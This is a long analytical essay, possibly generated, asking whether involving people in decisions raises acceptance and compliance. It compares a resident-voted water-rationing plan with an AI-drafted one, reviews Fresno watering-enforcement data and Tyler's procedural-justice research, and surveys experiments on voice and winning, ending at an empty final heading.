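# Legitimacy, acceptance and compliance as reasons to keep people involved in decisions

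## What does it mean to say that participation pays through acceptance?

Public participation means giving the people a decision affects a real part in making it, from stating a view to casting a binding vote. One old argument for it is that people accept and obey decisions more readily when they helped to make them. The argument has a new use now that AI systems can draft policies and might come to choose them, because it seems to give a reason for keeping people involved even where the AI would choose better.

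Suppose two towns in the same drought adopt identical water-rationing plans, which let households water their lawns three nights a week and fine heavy use at other times. In one town, residents debated the plan over several evenings and then voted for it. In the other, an AI system worked it out from reservoir levels and weather forecasts, and the council published it. If every household followed the rules, both towns would save the same amount of water. So if one reservoir is higher in September, the likely reason is that more households in that town left their sprinklers off on the nights when watering wasn't allowed, even though hardly anyone was checking.

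Fresno, California, limits summer watering to three nights a week. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports that 68% of households there broke the restrictions at least once in the summer of 2016, counting any use above 300 gallons an hour during prohibited hours as a violation. The city punished 0.4% of the violations. Under those conditions, a plan achieves much less than intended. The 2016 figures can't show whether residents would have complied more if they had chosen the rule themselves, because there was no comparable city where residents had done so.

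### An outcome-based reason

Many people think that taking part in decisions is good in itself. On this view, an adult has a claim to share in running her town, and the town wrongs her by excluding her, even if its water supply then improves. Evidence about compliance neither supports nor weakens this view.

The acceptance argument gives an outcome-based reason for participation, one that rests only on the results an arrangement brings about. Someone who sees no value in town meetings themselves could still want one simply because she expects people to keep their sprinklers off afterwards. If she learns that the meeting makes no difference to sprinkler use, she should give it up.

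Another outcome-based case for participation is that residents know things a planner doesn't, such as whose well is failing, and so come up with a better plan. According to the acceptance argument, even if the AI system's plan is better, the worse plan does more good because more people follow it. Management teachers make a similar argument. Decision Making for Leaders' *Importance of Commitment*, a page explaining one factor in a model of leadership decisions, says that many high-quality decisions have failed because the organisation lacked the commitment to carry them out. That is plausible, but the page gives no count of such failures, so the claim remains a hypothesis.

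### Legitimacy, acceptance and compliance

Several of the words in this argument slide into one another, so it helps to fix them early.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority or a rule is entitled to obedience. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority really has the right to rule, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also distinguishes these "descriptive" and "normative" concepts, and the theories it surveys show that an authority can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is normally justified when people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Taken alone, that test could favour an AI planner that nobody in town trusts. A swindler whom the public adores has perceived legitimacy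 but not normative legitimacy.

The acceptance argument depends on perceived legitimacy, because people's beliefs affect how they set their sprinkler timers. The political theorist David Beetham, whose objection the encyclopedia also reports, argues that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it, and that their believing it legitimate isn't enough. If a town's residents approved of the plan only because they were mistaken about where it came from, a survey would find high perceived legitimacy. But the plan would fail Beetham's test because it didn't meet the residents' own standards, and they might stop supporting it if they learned the truth.

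Acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision without trying to undo or evade it. Compliance is doing what a rule requires, for whatever reason. Voluntary compliance is narrower: obeying a rule when one could break it with little or no consequence. For example, a household complies voluntarily with a watering ban if it doesn't water its lawn at three in the morning, when no inspector is nearby. If it holds back because its meter sends the city a reading every fifteen minutes, it may just be avoiding the fine.

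Acceptance and compliance can move in opposite directions, as they did in Fresno. In the summer of 2018, the city randomly assigned households either to the usual inspectors or to automated enforcement, in which smart meters detected every violation. Under automation, violations fell by 17%, but complaints and disputes rose by 1,102%, and the city ended the programme. Compliance by itself is therefore weak evidence that people accept a rule, and a policy can fail because people don't accept it even when they are obeying it better than before. The experiment didn't test whether a vote beforehand would have reduced complaints, because Browne and colleagues varied how the city detected violations and how much it fined people, but not who made the rules.

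### Why belief should matter at all

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, gave the classic argument that rulers need their subjects' belief. He treated rule as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Habit, personal advantage, affection and ideals all help keep that probability high, but Weber judged that even together they are not a "sufficiently reliable basis" for rule, which normally also needs a belief in its legitimacy. The water plan shows why one might agree with him. People have no habit of obeying a new rule, and personal advantage is no reason to obey it when a green lawn is worth more to the owner than the small risk of a fine. An owner who believes the rule deserves obedience may still comply.

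But Weber supports only part of the acceptance argument. He names three grounds on which people believe in a ruler's legitimacy: the legality of the rules and of the officials acting under them, the sanctity of tradition, and devotion to an exceptional leader. Participation is not among them. If a lawful council adopted the AI system's plan by lawful steps, residents could believe in it on legal grounds without having taken part. Weber's account therefore supports the idea that belief steadies obedience, but leaves open whether participation produces belief. He also acknowledged that obedience does not always rest on belief. People may feign loyalty when it suits them, or submit because they are weak and have no acceptable alternative, and a ruler with a devoted staff and helpless subjects can drop even the pretence of legitimacy.

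In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) links participation to compliance. He uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to separate two ways of justifying a democratic government's claim to obedience. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, who can be expected to comply with laws because they made them and the laws express what they want. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, in which the state earns obedience by solving problems that individual action, markets and voluntary cooperation can't solve.

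The residents' plan has input legitimacy, while the AI system's plan has to rely mostly on output legitimacy. Still, if the AI system's plan keeps the taps running through August, residents may come to accept it for that reason alone. The acceptance argument therefore works only if having a part in the decision makes residents more willing to comply than good results alone would.

Scharpf claims in a footnote that governments without legitimacy could not count on voluntary compliance, so they would have to rely on force or the threat of it and would govern comparatively inefficiently. He calls this a presumption and doesn't test it. In the next footnote he raises a problem for the case for participation, asking why a mere chance to take part should persuade the losers of a vote to accept the result. The logic seems to him like that of a duel, where the loser of a fair fight has no grounds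 for complaint. He can see this working on candidates for office but finds it harder to see why it should persuade ordinary citizens. He also thinks that the will of a majority can justify a decision to the minority only where the two share a strong sense of common identity and the majority gives weight to the minority's welfare.

Legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies the distinction to AI. He uses "alignment" for whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, and "legitimacy" for what right anyone has to set those objectives and whether the people living under the system recognise that right. He concludes that a perfectly benevolent AI system could still face a legitimacy crisis. His main precedent is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise but still faced a revolt over who had made them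 the rule-setters. This is a reasonable precedent for protest and regulation, but a weaker one for whether people quietly break rules they didn't choose, which is the question that matters for the water plan.

### The four links

Put as a causal claim, the argument has four links:

1. Participation raises perceived fairness. Residents who had a part in making the plan think the process fairer than they would if the plan had simply arrived.
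2. Fairness raises acceptance. People who think the process fair are more willing to live with the plan, including people who wanted a different one.
3. Acceptance changes behaviour. The willingness shows up in sprinklers that stay off, and not only in survey answers.
4. Behaviour changes results. Enough sprinklers stay off, in gardens that use enough water, for the reservoir to gain.

A break in any one of these defeats the argument, however strong the others are.

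Breaks are easy to imagine. Researchers use the term procedural justice for the perceived fairness of how someone makes a decision and how they treat people in the process. Tyler and Mentovich, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide it into the fairness of the decision-making, which covers voice and neutrality, and the fairness of the treatment, which covers trust and respect. Voice here is the chance to state one's views to whoever decides, without power over the decision. Of the four ingredients, voice is the only one that requires residents to take part. An AI system that applied the same rule to every street and explained itself courteously might score well on the other three, and then the fairness gap between the two towns could be small from the start. (Tom Tyler's own research on why people obey the law bears mostly on what follows from fairness once people perceive it.)

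Acceptance could also fail to change behaviour for practical reasons. Browne and colleagues raise the possibility that Fresno households programme their sprinklers at the start of the summer and find it a nuisance to change them. A resident might vote for the plan in June, think it entirely fair, and still water on the wrong nights because her timer has its May settings.

Even when every link in the chain from participation to behaviour holds, the effect can shrink along the way. Suppose that participation shifts perceived fairness a lot and that each later link passes on half of the effect, a fraction invented for illustration. Acceptance then moves half as far as fairness did, and behaviour a quarter as far, so a striking result in a survey about fairness could accompany a barely visible change in metered water use.

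Participation might also raise compliance for reasons unrelated to fairness. People who attended three evening meetings about watering nights probably know which nights they are. That knowledge would be a real benefit of the meetings, but it is separate from acceptance, and a leaflet might provide much of it for less money.

### A break-even model

How much extra compliance would the residents' plan need? A small model gives a feel for the sizes involved. All its numbers are invented.

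Let q be the value of a policy if everyone complied, c the share of people who do comply, and k the cost of participation (meetings, staff time, delay) in the same units as q. Participation pays when

q(people) × c(people) − k > q(AI) × c(AI)

The two plans might instead differ, with the AI system's plan worth 100 at full compliance and the residents' plan worth 90. Participation reduces the net benefit by 5. In the town with the AI system's plan, 60% of people comply, so that plan delivers 100 × 0.60 = 60.

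If 75% comply with the residents' plan, it delivers 90 × 0.75 − 5 = 62.5, slightly more than the 60 delivered without participation. If taking part in the decision changes nobody's behaviour and compliance stays at 60%, the residents' plan delivers 90 × 0.60 − 5 = 49, well below 60. The two options break even when 90 × c(people) − 5 = 60, so c(people) = 65/90, or about 0.72.

So participation has to raise compliance by about 12 percentage points. Between 6 and 7 of those points make up for the weaker plan, and between 5 and 6 offset the burden of the meetings. If the two plans were identical, each worth 100, a rise of 5 points would be enough. The required rise also depends on c(AI). Once compliance with the AI system's plan passes 85%, the residents' plan can't match it even if everyone follows it, so enforcement that made rules impossible to break would be a serious problem for the argument.

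The model's biggest assumption is that each additional complying household adds the same value. Water systems may not work that way. Suppose the reservoir runs dry unless 70% of people comply, and that a plan delivers its full value above that point and nothing below it. The residents' plan, with 75% compliance, is then worth 85 after costs, while the AI system's plan, with 60%, is worth nothing. If the threshold were 55%, both plans would succeed with the same compliance rates, and the AI system's plan would be better, at 100 to 85.

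It also matters whose compliance one counts, and in what units. Automated enforcement in Fresno cut the number of violating households by 8% a month, the number of violations by 17% and summer water use by about 3%. These percentages have different bases, so they are compatible, but a single c doesn't show which one was chosen. That choice affects the result, since the water saved by ten compliant households with small lawns can't make up for one household that floods an acre.

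Quality and compliance are also independent in the model, but Scharpf gives a reason to doubt that independence. If good results win acceptance by themselves, a better plan will tend to have a higher c. He also notes that the search for consensus can block any effective solution where people's interests conflict, so q(people) might fall well below 90 in those cases. Residents with useful local knowledge would raise q(people).

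Finally, the model gives both towns the same enforcement at the same cost, and it covers a single season in which both plans survive. Fresno's automated enforcement did not last. After the complaints, the city suspended the fines, weakened the conservation rules, then adopted new rules that in effect outlawed automated enforcement, and returned to using inspectors. A fuller model would multiply each plan's yearly value by the number of years it lasts, so acceptance could matter through how long a plan lasts as well as through c.

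## Do people obey authorities because they think them legitimate?

Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, has made the best-known argument that people obey authorities because they think them legitimate. Most of the evidence comes from studies of policing, in which researchers have asked people how officers treat them, whether the police deserve to be obeyed, and whether they themselves keep the law. If Tyler is right, a fair process can lead people to obey rules that a city would otherwise have to enforce with inspectors and fines.

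### Tyler's model

The model starts with procedural justice, meaning fair decision-making (voice and neutrality) and fair treatment (respect and trustworthy motives). An inspector who finds a householder's sprinklers running on a forbidden night can be fair in these ways whether or not he fines her. He gives her voice if he lets her explain that the timer is broken before he decides. He is neutral if he applies the same rule to her as to her neighbours. He shows respect by speaking politely, and she'll think his motives trustworthy if she believes he wants to save water and isn't just filling a quota of fines.

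According to the model, her judgement of the process then affects how legitimate she thinks the authority is. Tyler and Mentovich divide perceived legitimacy into a felt obligation to obey and trust and confidence in the authority. The obligation matters most for the water plan, because someone who feels it will follow a rule she dislikes. The last step is compliance, which should continue when no inspector is present.

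Chan, Bradford and Stott (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing*, trace two explanations of why polite treatment might make people feel obliged to obey. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that people want a say because it gives them some indirect control over the outcome. This explains why having a say matters but not why courtesy does, since courtesy gives nobody any control. Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind later proposed that people read their treatment as information about their standing in a group they care about. On this view, an officer who listens shows the householder that she counts. If people want a say only for the control it gives them, it should stop mattering once they learn that nothing they say can change the decision, but if it also signals their standing,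 it could keep some of its value.

### The contrast with deterrence

The rival explanation is that people obey because they fear punishment. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, accept that deterrence can work, but argue that its effects are usually small and come mainly from the certainty of punishment, much less from its severity. Making punishment certain is expensive because somebody has to keep watching. They conclude that perceived legitimacy shapes law-related behaviour at least as much as the perceived risk of punishment does, and that authorities should use it to supplement deterrence.

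Tyler said in *Common Law S4 Ep 4*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast episode, that people follow rules while an officer is standing in front of them, but a city wants them to keep doing so after the officer leaves. If they do because they think the authority is legitimate, the city can gradually spend less on surveillance. Tyler and Mentovich add that regulating people through threats can weaken their own commitment to the rules, so threats and legitimacy may sometimes work against each other.

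The cost argument was stronger before smart meters like Fresno's could do the watching.

### The Chicago study

Tyler's main early evidence is the survey behind his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which Hamilton describes in *Understanding Legal Compliance* (1991). In spring 1984, interviewers spoke by phone with a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents for about 25 minutes each. They asked how people viewed the police and courts, how far they complied with the law, and what dealings they'd had with the police or courts in the previous year. A year later, they interviewed 804 of the residents again, chosen at random.

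Tyler compared several influences on compliance, including the perceived risk of punishment, personal morality and the legitimacy of the authorities. Hamilton reports that morality and legitimacy mattered most. Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals. Legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the procedures were fair, and their sense of fairness came largely from things other than winning, such as the chance to express themselves. In the podcast interview, Tyler made the more modest claim that legitimacy matters as much as the risk of being caught.

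In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler observes that parts of the American public see nothing morally wrong in breaking certain laws, including those on parking and copying software. They probably see watering a lawn on the wrong night the same way. If so, few of them will follow a watering rule out of conscience, and compliance will depend more on whether they think the authority legitimate.

Some people are deferential, and will both praise the police and keep the law. If Tyler had interviewed everyone once, such people could have produced the whole correlation between seeing the authorities as legitimate and obeying the law. Because he interviewed the same people twice, he could check whether a change in someone's view of the authorities went along with a change in her behaviour. A fixed trait like deference can't explain that, but a new job or new friends might change both at once.

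The panel part of the study also has the thinnest evidence. To examine the effect of encounters with the police or courts, Tyler used only people who had had personal contact with them and a stake in the result, 652 in the first wave and 291 in the second. Hamilton points out that more than one causal model may fit such data equally well, and she calls the panel analyses the results "most in need of careful replication". She also suspects that the theory has limits outside stable, prosperous democracies. Fair procedures can give an authority more time to deal with unhappy citizens, but letting people speak freely about a food shortage may not help much if they still don't have enough to eat.

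### What the pooled studies show

Many researchers have since found similar correlations in the United States and elsewhere. *Procedural Justice in Policing* lists studies from Australia, China, England, Israel, Slovenia and South Korea.

Criminologists have also pooled 64 studies from 1990 to early 2018, comprising 95 samples and 196 effect sizes, and found that legitimacy predicted compliance with the law better than procedural justice did. Perceived fairness predicted legitimacy, which in turn predicted compliance. Fairness also predicted compliance directly, but only weakly, and that direct link disappeared when the analysts kept only the studies that followed people over time. This restriction also left them with less data, which makes a weak effect harder to find. Results varied a great deal between studies, and one group of them showed modest signs of publication bias.

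If fairness increases compliance only by increasing legitimacy, even a town meeting that everyone considers very fair will not reduce water use unless it also convinces residents that they ought to obey the watering rule.

Chan and colleagues pooled 123 studies with 200,966 participants and found that social identity linked fairness to legitimacy. People who thought the police fair tended to identify more with the police or the community, and those who identified more tended to think the police legitimate. The results did not support either of two theories about who cares most about fair policing. One predicted that it would matter most to people who already identify strongly with the group the police represent. The other predicted that it would matter most to people who are unsure of their relationship with the police, because they have more to learn from how officers treat them. The correlation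 between fairness and legitimacy was stronger among younger people and in more developed countries. Chan and colleagues did not examine whether legitimacy affects behaviour.

In *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2013) pooled 28 experiments and quasi-experiments on programmes meant to make policing fairer. The programmes raised compliance and cooperation (odds ratio 1.62), which the reviewers combined because there were so few studies. They also raised perceived procedural justice (1.47) and satisfaction and confidence (1.75). The effect on legitimacy itself was not statistically significant. A longer version of the review (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), which covers 30 studies, reports a significant increase in legitimacy, so that result seems to depend on which studies are included.

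An odds ratio of 1.62 would raise a group's compliance from 50% to about 62%. In the invented town where 60% of people follow the AI system's plan, it would raise compliance to about 71%, just short of the 72% at which the residents' weaker plan breaks even. An effect of this size would therefore matter, though perhaps not enough to decide the question. But the figure comes from eight evaluations in five studies, none of which had people vote on anything. It also combines compliance with cooperation, and some of what it counts is people's stated willingness to comply.

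### Do law-abiding people just like the police?

If a survey finds that people who see the police as legitimate break fewer laws, legitimacy may be causing the obedience, but there are other possible explanations. People who shoplift might decide that the police are unfair because this makes shoplifting easier to live with. A strict upbringing might produce both respect for the police and good behaviour. And because researchers often measure compliance by asking people about it, some people might say that they respect the police and obey the law just to look respectable.

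Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that research has not shown the associations to be causal. They reply to Tyler that their objection is more basic than a lack of randomised experiments, which is how he had read an earlier version of their argument. Family, community, culture and history shape people's views of the police over a lifetime, and it would be surprising if one polite conversation with an officer changed them much. *The limits of procedural justice* similarly finds convincing evidence that fairness and legitimacy are associated, but little evidence that deliberate efforts to police fairly will make the public much more cooperative.

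Nagin and Telep are especially doubtful about crimes such as robbery, since nearly everyone already thinks the law is right to forbid them, whatever they think of the police. This doubt applies less to a watering rule, which lacks that independent support. They also hold that fair treatment is worth having whether or not it reduces crime. That may well be true, but it doesn't support the acceptance argument, which depends on the effects of fair treatment.

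Researchers in New Hampshire tested part of the reverse explanation. They surveyed adolescents between 2009 and 2012 about the police and their own delinquency, then had almost 400 of them read a story in which an officer refuses a teenager a permit. The researchers varied whether the officer let the teenager speak and whether he was impartial. Readers thought him fairer and more legitimate when he did either. Their earlier opinions of the police didn't predict how fair they thought him, which counts against the idea that people who like the police see whatever they do as fair. However, those opinions did predict how legitimate they thought him, even when recorded 31 months before. More delinquent readers thought him less fair, but not consistently. So both sides are partly right, at least about a fictional officer, because his legitimacy depended on both his behavior and readers' earlier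 opinions of the police.

### Randomised trials

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial that most directly tests the whole chain. It ran for nine months in each of Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers selected 120 crime hot spots (residential street segments with a lot of crime) and randomly assigned half of them to 14 officers who had received 40 hours of training in voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. The other half went to 14 officers who had received half a day of training in hot-spot tactics.

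The training made officers behave more fairly. Observers rode along without knowing which group an officer belonged to, and recorded 508 interactions. The trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on an overall index of fair behaviour, were disrespectful less often, and made over 60% fewer arrests.

Compared with people on the other streets, residents became less likely to think that police harassed people on their block or used too much force. But they didn't rate the police as significantly fairer overall or more legitimate, either on their own street or across the city. Recorded crime incidents nevertheless fell by 14% relative to the comparison streets.

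The outcome improved, but the belief that was supposed to improve it barely changed, and Weisburd and colleagues say their findings don't support Tyler's overall process model. One possible reason is that untrained officers kept answering emergency calls, and the trained ones supplied only about half to three-fifths of police time on their streets. The survey also sampled residents in general, many of whom may never have spoken to a trained officer. And the differences were about 0.1 standard deviations, while the trial was designed to detect effects of roughly 0.2 or more, so it could have missed a small real effect.

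The fall in crime is also uncertain. Incident data depend on officers writing reports, and officers who make fewer arrests may also write fewer reports. Weisburd and colleagues answer that the effect was, if anything, larger in Cambridge, where officers in both groups made few arrests. But calls from the public, which don't depend on officers' reports, fell by only about 9%, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison after the trial ended wasn't statistically significant either.

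Experiments with written scenarios have supported the model more strongly, perhaps because every participant sees how the officer behaves. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, about 300 people considered an officer who acted either fairly or unfairly, and those in the fair group rated the police as more legitimate (3.28 against 2.80). Posch used data from a Scottish randomised trial and several online experiments to study the intermediate steps, including whether fair treatment increases compliance and willingness to cooperate by making the police seem more legitimate. The results support the theory. But it is easy to say online that one would obey the law, so they are weaker evidence of what people actually do, such as whether they run their sprinklers at three in the morning.

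The experiment in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* suggests that fair treatment can't easily make up for punishing acts people think are right. It varied both how fairly police behaved and whether the roughly 500 participants morally agreed with the punished act. Fair procedure raised the department's average legitimacy score from 3.57 to 4.29, but agreement with the punished act lowered it by more, from 4.50 to 3.36. A resident who thinks she has every right to water her vegetables on a Tuesday may resent the fine however nicely the inspector explains it, because she objects to the rule itself.

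In *Legitimacy-based policing*, Tyler (2025) confidently restates the theory, writing that criminologists have found support for it in studies of courts, police and prisons, and that it is an effective alternative to coercion which provokes less resistance. Correlations and experiments on attitudes support him. The hot-spots trial is the most relevant test of the claim that fairer policing makes people more law-abiding by making them think the police legitimate, and it did not find this effect. In a 2017 exchange, Tyler largely agreed with his critics that experimental evidence was scarce, and they differed mainly over how bluntly to tell policymakers so. The evidence has grown since then, but not enough to justify telling a water department that fairness will change how people use water.

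### Being heard is not the same as making the rules

Even if every step of Tyler's model held, we would learn little from it about participation, because voice is only one of its four elements and police training usually combines them all. In the hot-spots trial, the trained officers gave people more voice but were also more neutral and more respectful, so we can't tell how much of any effect came from listening. The New Hampshire study varied voice separately, but it measured opinions about a fictional officer.

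The voice in these studies is also limited. A driver who explains herself at a traffic stop may influence whether she gets a ticket, but not what the speed limit is. Tyler's theory goes further, since Tyler and colleagues count public participation in designing policing policies as a source of legitimacy, and Tyler and Nobo say in *Legitimacy-Based Policing and the Promotion of Community Vitality* that experts' preferences alone shouldn't settle such decisions. But the trials and surveys mostly concern how officers apply rules made by others. A city could follow all the advice from those trials and surveys and still adopt the AI system's water plan without consulting anyone, as long as it sent out patient, even-handed inspectors. To find out whether participation adds anything, researchers have to hold courtesy constant and vary only the chance to speak, as some laboratory experiments do,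 or vary whether people voted on the rule.

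## Does having a say make people accept a decision that goes against them?

Suppose the council in the drought town holds a hearing before adopting the AI system's water plan. A woman with a large vegetable garden argues against the three-night limit, and the councillors listen but adopt the plan unchanged. The acceptance argument depends heavily on whether she then follows the plan, because neighbours who already liked it would probably have followed it without a hearing. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people who wanted a different decision accept the one they got.

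Psychologists have studied situations like hers in the laboratory since the 1970s, often varying only whether people get to speak. They have found fairly consistently that getting to speak makes a procedure seem fairer. It is less clear whether it also makes losing more acceptable, and by how much.

### Two reasons to want a say

Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control from decision control. A person has process control when she can influence what the decider hears, for instance by presenting her own evidence. She has decision control when she can determine the result. The gardener at the hearing has some process control and no decision control. In a referendum she would have a tiny amount of decision control, as one voter among thousands.

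People tend to judge a procedure fairer when they have had a chance to state their views. Psychologists now call this the voice effect, using a word that the psychologist Robert Folger (1977) brought into this research. Thibaut and Walker's instrumental explanation is that people speak to get the outcome they want. Lind and Tyler's relational explanation is that being asked shows people that they count.

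It matters to a council which of these is right. If the first is the whole story, the gardener may not bother with a fourth hearing after three defeats. If the second is right as well, the council may gain some acceptance even from residents who had no hope of changing its mind. (It might then be tempted to stage hearings that it means to ignore, which can provoke a backlash.)

### Speaking after the decision

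In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested the two explanations against each other in an experiment with 179 participants, who worked towards a goal that an experimenter set. One group had no chance to comment on the goal. A second group gave their views before the experimenter set it. A third group gave their views only afterwards, when they could no longer change it.

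If people value having a say only because it might change the decision, the last group should have reacted like the people who never spoke. Any difference between those two groups must come from something else, such as the respect shown by inviting people to speak.

The people who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, those who spoke too late to affect it thought it less fair, and those who never spoke thought it least fair. So people seem to value both the chance to influence a decision and being asked. Still, people have much less to lose from a goal in a laboratory task than from a rule that may kill their tomatoes, and someone can think a procedure fair without going along with its result.

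Participants who spoke after the experimenter had fixed the goal still felt that they had some control, although they had none. Perhaps they hoped that the experimenter would change the goal. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites earlier research in which people who spoke after a decision often thought that they might still affect what they got. If that happened here, some of the late speakers' gain was instrumental, and the experiment makes the symbolic effect look larger than it is.

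### Does voice work by making people expect to win?

Hildreth and colleagues were more direct and asked people what they expected. They gave 129 students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would win $5. Some students then explained why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenters told the other students that people normally got to do this, but that they would write about their hometowns instead.

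Students who had made their case were roughly 0.6 standard deviations more confident of winning. As a group they were bound to be wrong, because only half of the contestants could win, however many argued for themselves. Hildreth and colleagues compare this with runners who all grow more confident in good weather.

Students with voice rated the procedure fairer (6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale). If the instrumental explanation were complete, their extra confidence of winning should account for this difference, but the researchers could not detect that it explained any of it. In a second study, with 355 participants, the researchers also asked how far the experiment made people feel valued and respected. These feelings helped explain why people with voice thought the procedure fairer, but only in comparison with people whom the experimenters had openly refused a say. Participants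 reported feeling valued and rated the procedure's fairness at about the same time, so a good mood may have raised both ratings.

That exception fits an earlier finding by Kees van den Bos and colleagues that people who have come to expect a say judge a procedure as less fair when they lose that say. In the second study, some people wrote about their hometowns and never learned that anyone had a chance to argue for their ideas. They felt more valued than the people who knew about that chance but didn't get it. A town that has always held hearings on its water rules may therefore lose more by abolishing the hearings than another town would gain by introducing them.

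People also differ in how much they want a say. Platow, Huo and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identification Predicts Desires and Expectations for Voice*, asked 186 Australian students how much they wanted and expected a say in politics. The average was 4.19 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. Students who identified more strongly with Australia wanted a say more, as the relational explanation would suggest, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

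### Being kinder to someone who ruled against you

A person who feels valued may still resist the decision. In *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska looked for a change in behaviour by letting people spend money on whoever had decided their case.

Each group had three participants. Two of them counted zeros on screens of zeros and ones. One had 12 screens to solve and earned 150 units for each, while the other had only 4 and earned 50 for each, so together they produced 2,000 units. The third participant, who received a flat fee, had to divide the units fairly between them. The busier worker could claim 1,800 units based on value produced, 1,500 based on screens solved, or 1,000 based on an equal split. In one version of the experiment, he told the third participant what division he thought fair. In another, he could also write a message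 of up to 800 characters. In the control version, he sent nothing.

The busier worker then received another 1,000 units, worth €5, and could give any part of them to the decider. He didn't yet know how she had divided the money, so he chose a gift for each of the 21 divisions she could have made. Workers without voice gave 103 units on average. Those who had named a fair division gave 210, and those who could also write a message gave 181, so the chance to add a written argument apparently didn't increase the gifts.

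Voice had a positive effect even on workers who lost. The average gift was higher with voice however the money was divided. When the worker received between a quarter and half of the money, a share that no obvious standard of fairness supported, most of the differences were still at least marginally significant. When he received less than a quarter, the differences could easily have been due to chance. So voice may help more with ordinary disappointments than with outcomes that seem outrageous.

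When Kleine and colleagues replaced the decider with a charity, voice did not raise gifts, so it probably changed how people felt about the decider rather than simply making them more generous. People with a voice thought they had more influence but did not expect more money. This may help with the puzzle about late speakers, because people can evidently feel influential without expecting a better result. Even workers in the control version, who had no way to influence the decider, rated their influence at 1.90 out of 10.

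There are reasons for caution. Almost all of the effect came from women, whose average gifts more than doubled while men's hardly changed, and the researchers hadn't predicted this. The worker also had no way to disobey the division, so the gifts show goodwill towards the decider, not compliance with her decision. The gardener, for example, might think better of the council after the hearing and still water on the wrong nights. When the researchers asked directly, workers' average acceptance of the decision was 6.41 out of 10 without voice and 7.52 and 7.37 in the two conditions with it. Only the difference between 6.41 and 7.52 was statistically significant.

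The decider in this experiment also had nothing to gain from her ruling. Kleine and colleagues describe an experiment by Ong and colleagues (2012) in which the decider did. One person proposed how to split a sum with another, who could refuse and leave both with nothing. The lowest offer the second person would accept went up when they had first told the proposer what they wanted, but went down when they had told the experimenter instead. Asking someone for a fair share and then getting less seems to hurt more when that person keeps the difference. If councillors exempt their own golf club from the watering rules, residents might be less willing to accept the decision if they were asked for their views first.

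### How much more does winning matter?

Political scientists in Sweden have made the main challenge to the acceptance argument. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue that democratic governments can do little to gain acceptance of their policies by changing how they decide. They think acceptance depends most on outcome favourability, or how far a decision matches what a person wanted.

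They ran 27 experiments that varied both the procedure and the result. In 18, people read that local politicians, expert administrators or voters in a referendum had made a decision, such as whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave high school classes about $290 on average to donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. Everyone then said how fair the decision-making was and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision".

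Getting the preferred result raised acceptance about twice as much as the better procedure did, even when that procedure was a direct vote, probably the strongest option a government has. Whether experts or elected politicians made the decision rarely mattered. In one experiment, letting a class discuss the options before voting didn't make the vote seem fairer, perhaps because the students already had a more powerful way to take part.

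These results are compatible with the strong correlations between fairness and acceptance that procedural justice researchers report. As an invented example, suppose that fairness and acceptance are measured from 0 to 1, that a vote raises perceived fairness by 0.2, and that acceptance rises by half as much as perceived fairness does. The vote then raises acceptance by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But people who win also tend to call the procedure fair. If winning also raises perceived fairness by 0.2, it raises acceptance by 0.1 through fairness, and if it adds another 0.1 directly, its total effect is 0.2, twice that of the vote. A survey would find that people who think the procedure fair tend to accept the decision, and researchers could easily attribute to the procedure an effect that came partly from winning.

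In the Swedish experiments, winning made people rate the procedure as fairer in 25 of 27 cases. The two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found that people thought a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. One participant in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of AI tools for collective decisions, admitted questioning the legitimacy of the process only when a proposal failed.

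The creativity contest gives a similar ratio, with winning raising people's ratings of the experience a little over twice as much as having a voice did. After learning their results, which the experimenters had assigned at random, winners rated the experience 0.66 points higher than losers did, and people with a voice rated it about 0.29 points higher than people without one. Hildreth and colleagues also report that the result explained about 7% of the variation in these ratings and voice about 2%. That gap looks bigger because the share of variation explained grows with the square of the effect.

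Esaiasson and colleagues are right that winning matters more than having a vote, but a 2-to-1 ratio damages the acceptance argument less than they suggest. A council can't make everybody win, and if a vote has the same effect on winners and losers, it would make up for half of the losers' disappointment, which is a large effect.

In their last and more worrying experiment, they asked 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, then a heated political issue. People thought a referendum was fairer than leaving the decision to the elected council, but holding one had only a small effect on acceptance, which could have been due to chance. Getting the result they preferred had a large effect. An elected council already has some democratic standing, so the contrast was milder than one between a referendum and an unelected planner. Still, the finding matters because this was the project's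 only random sample of the adult population.

### When people think the decision is wrong

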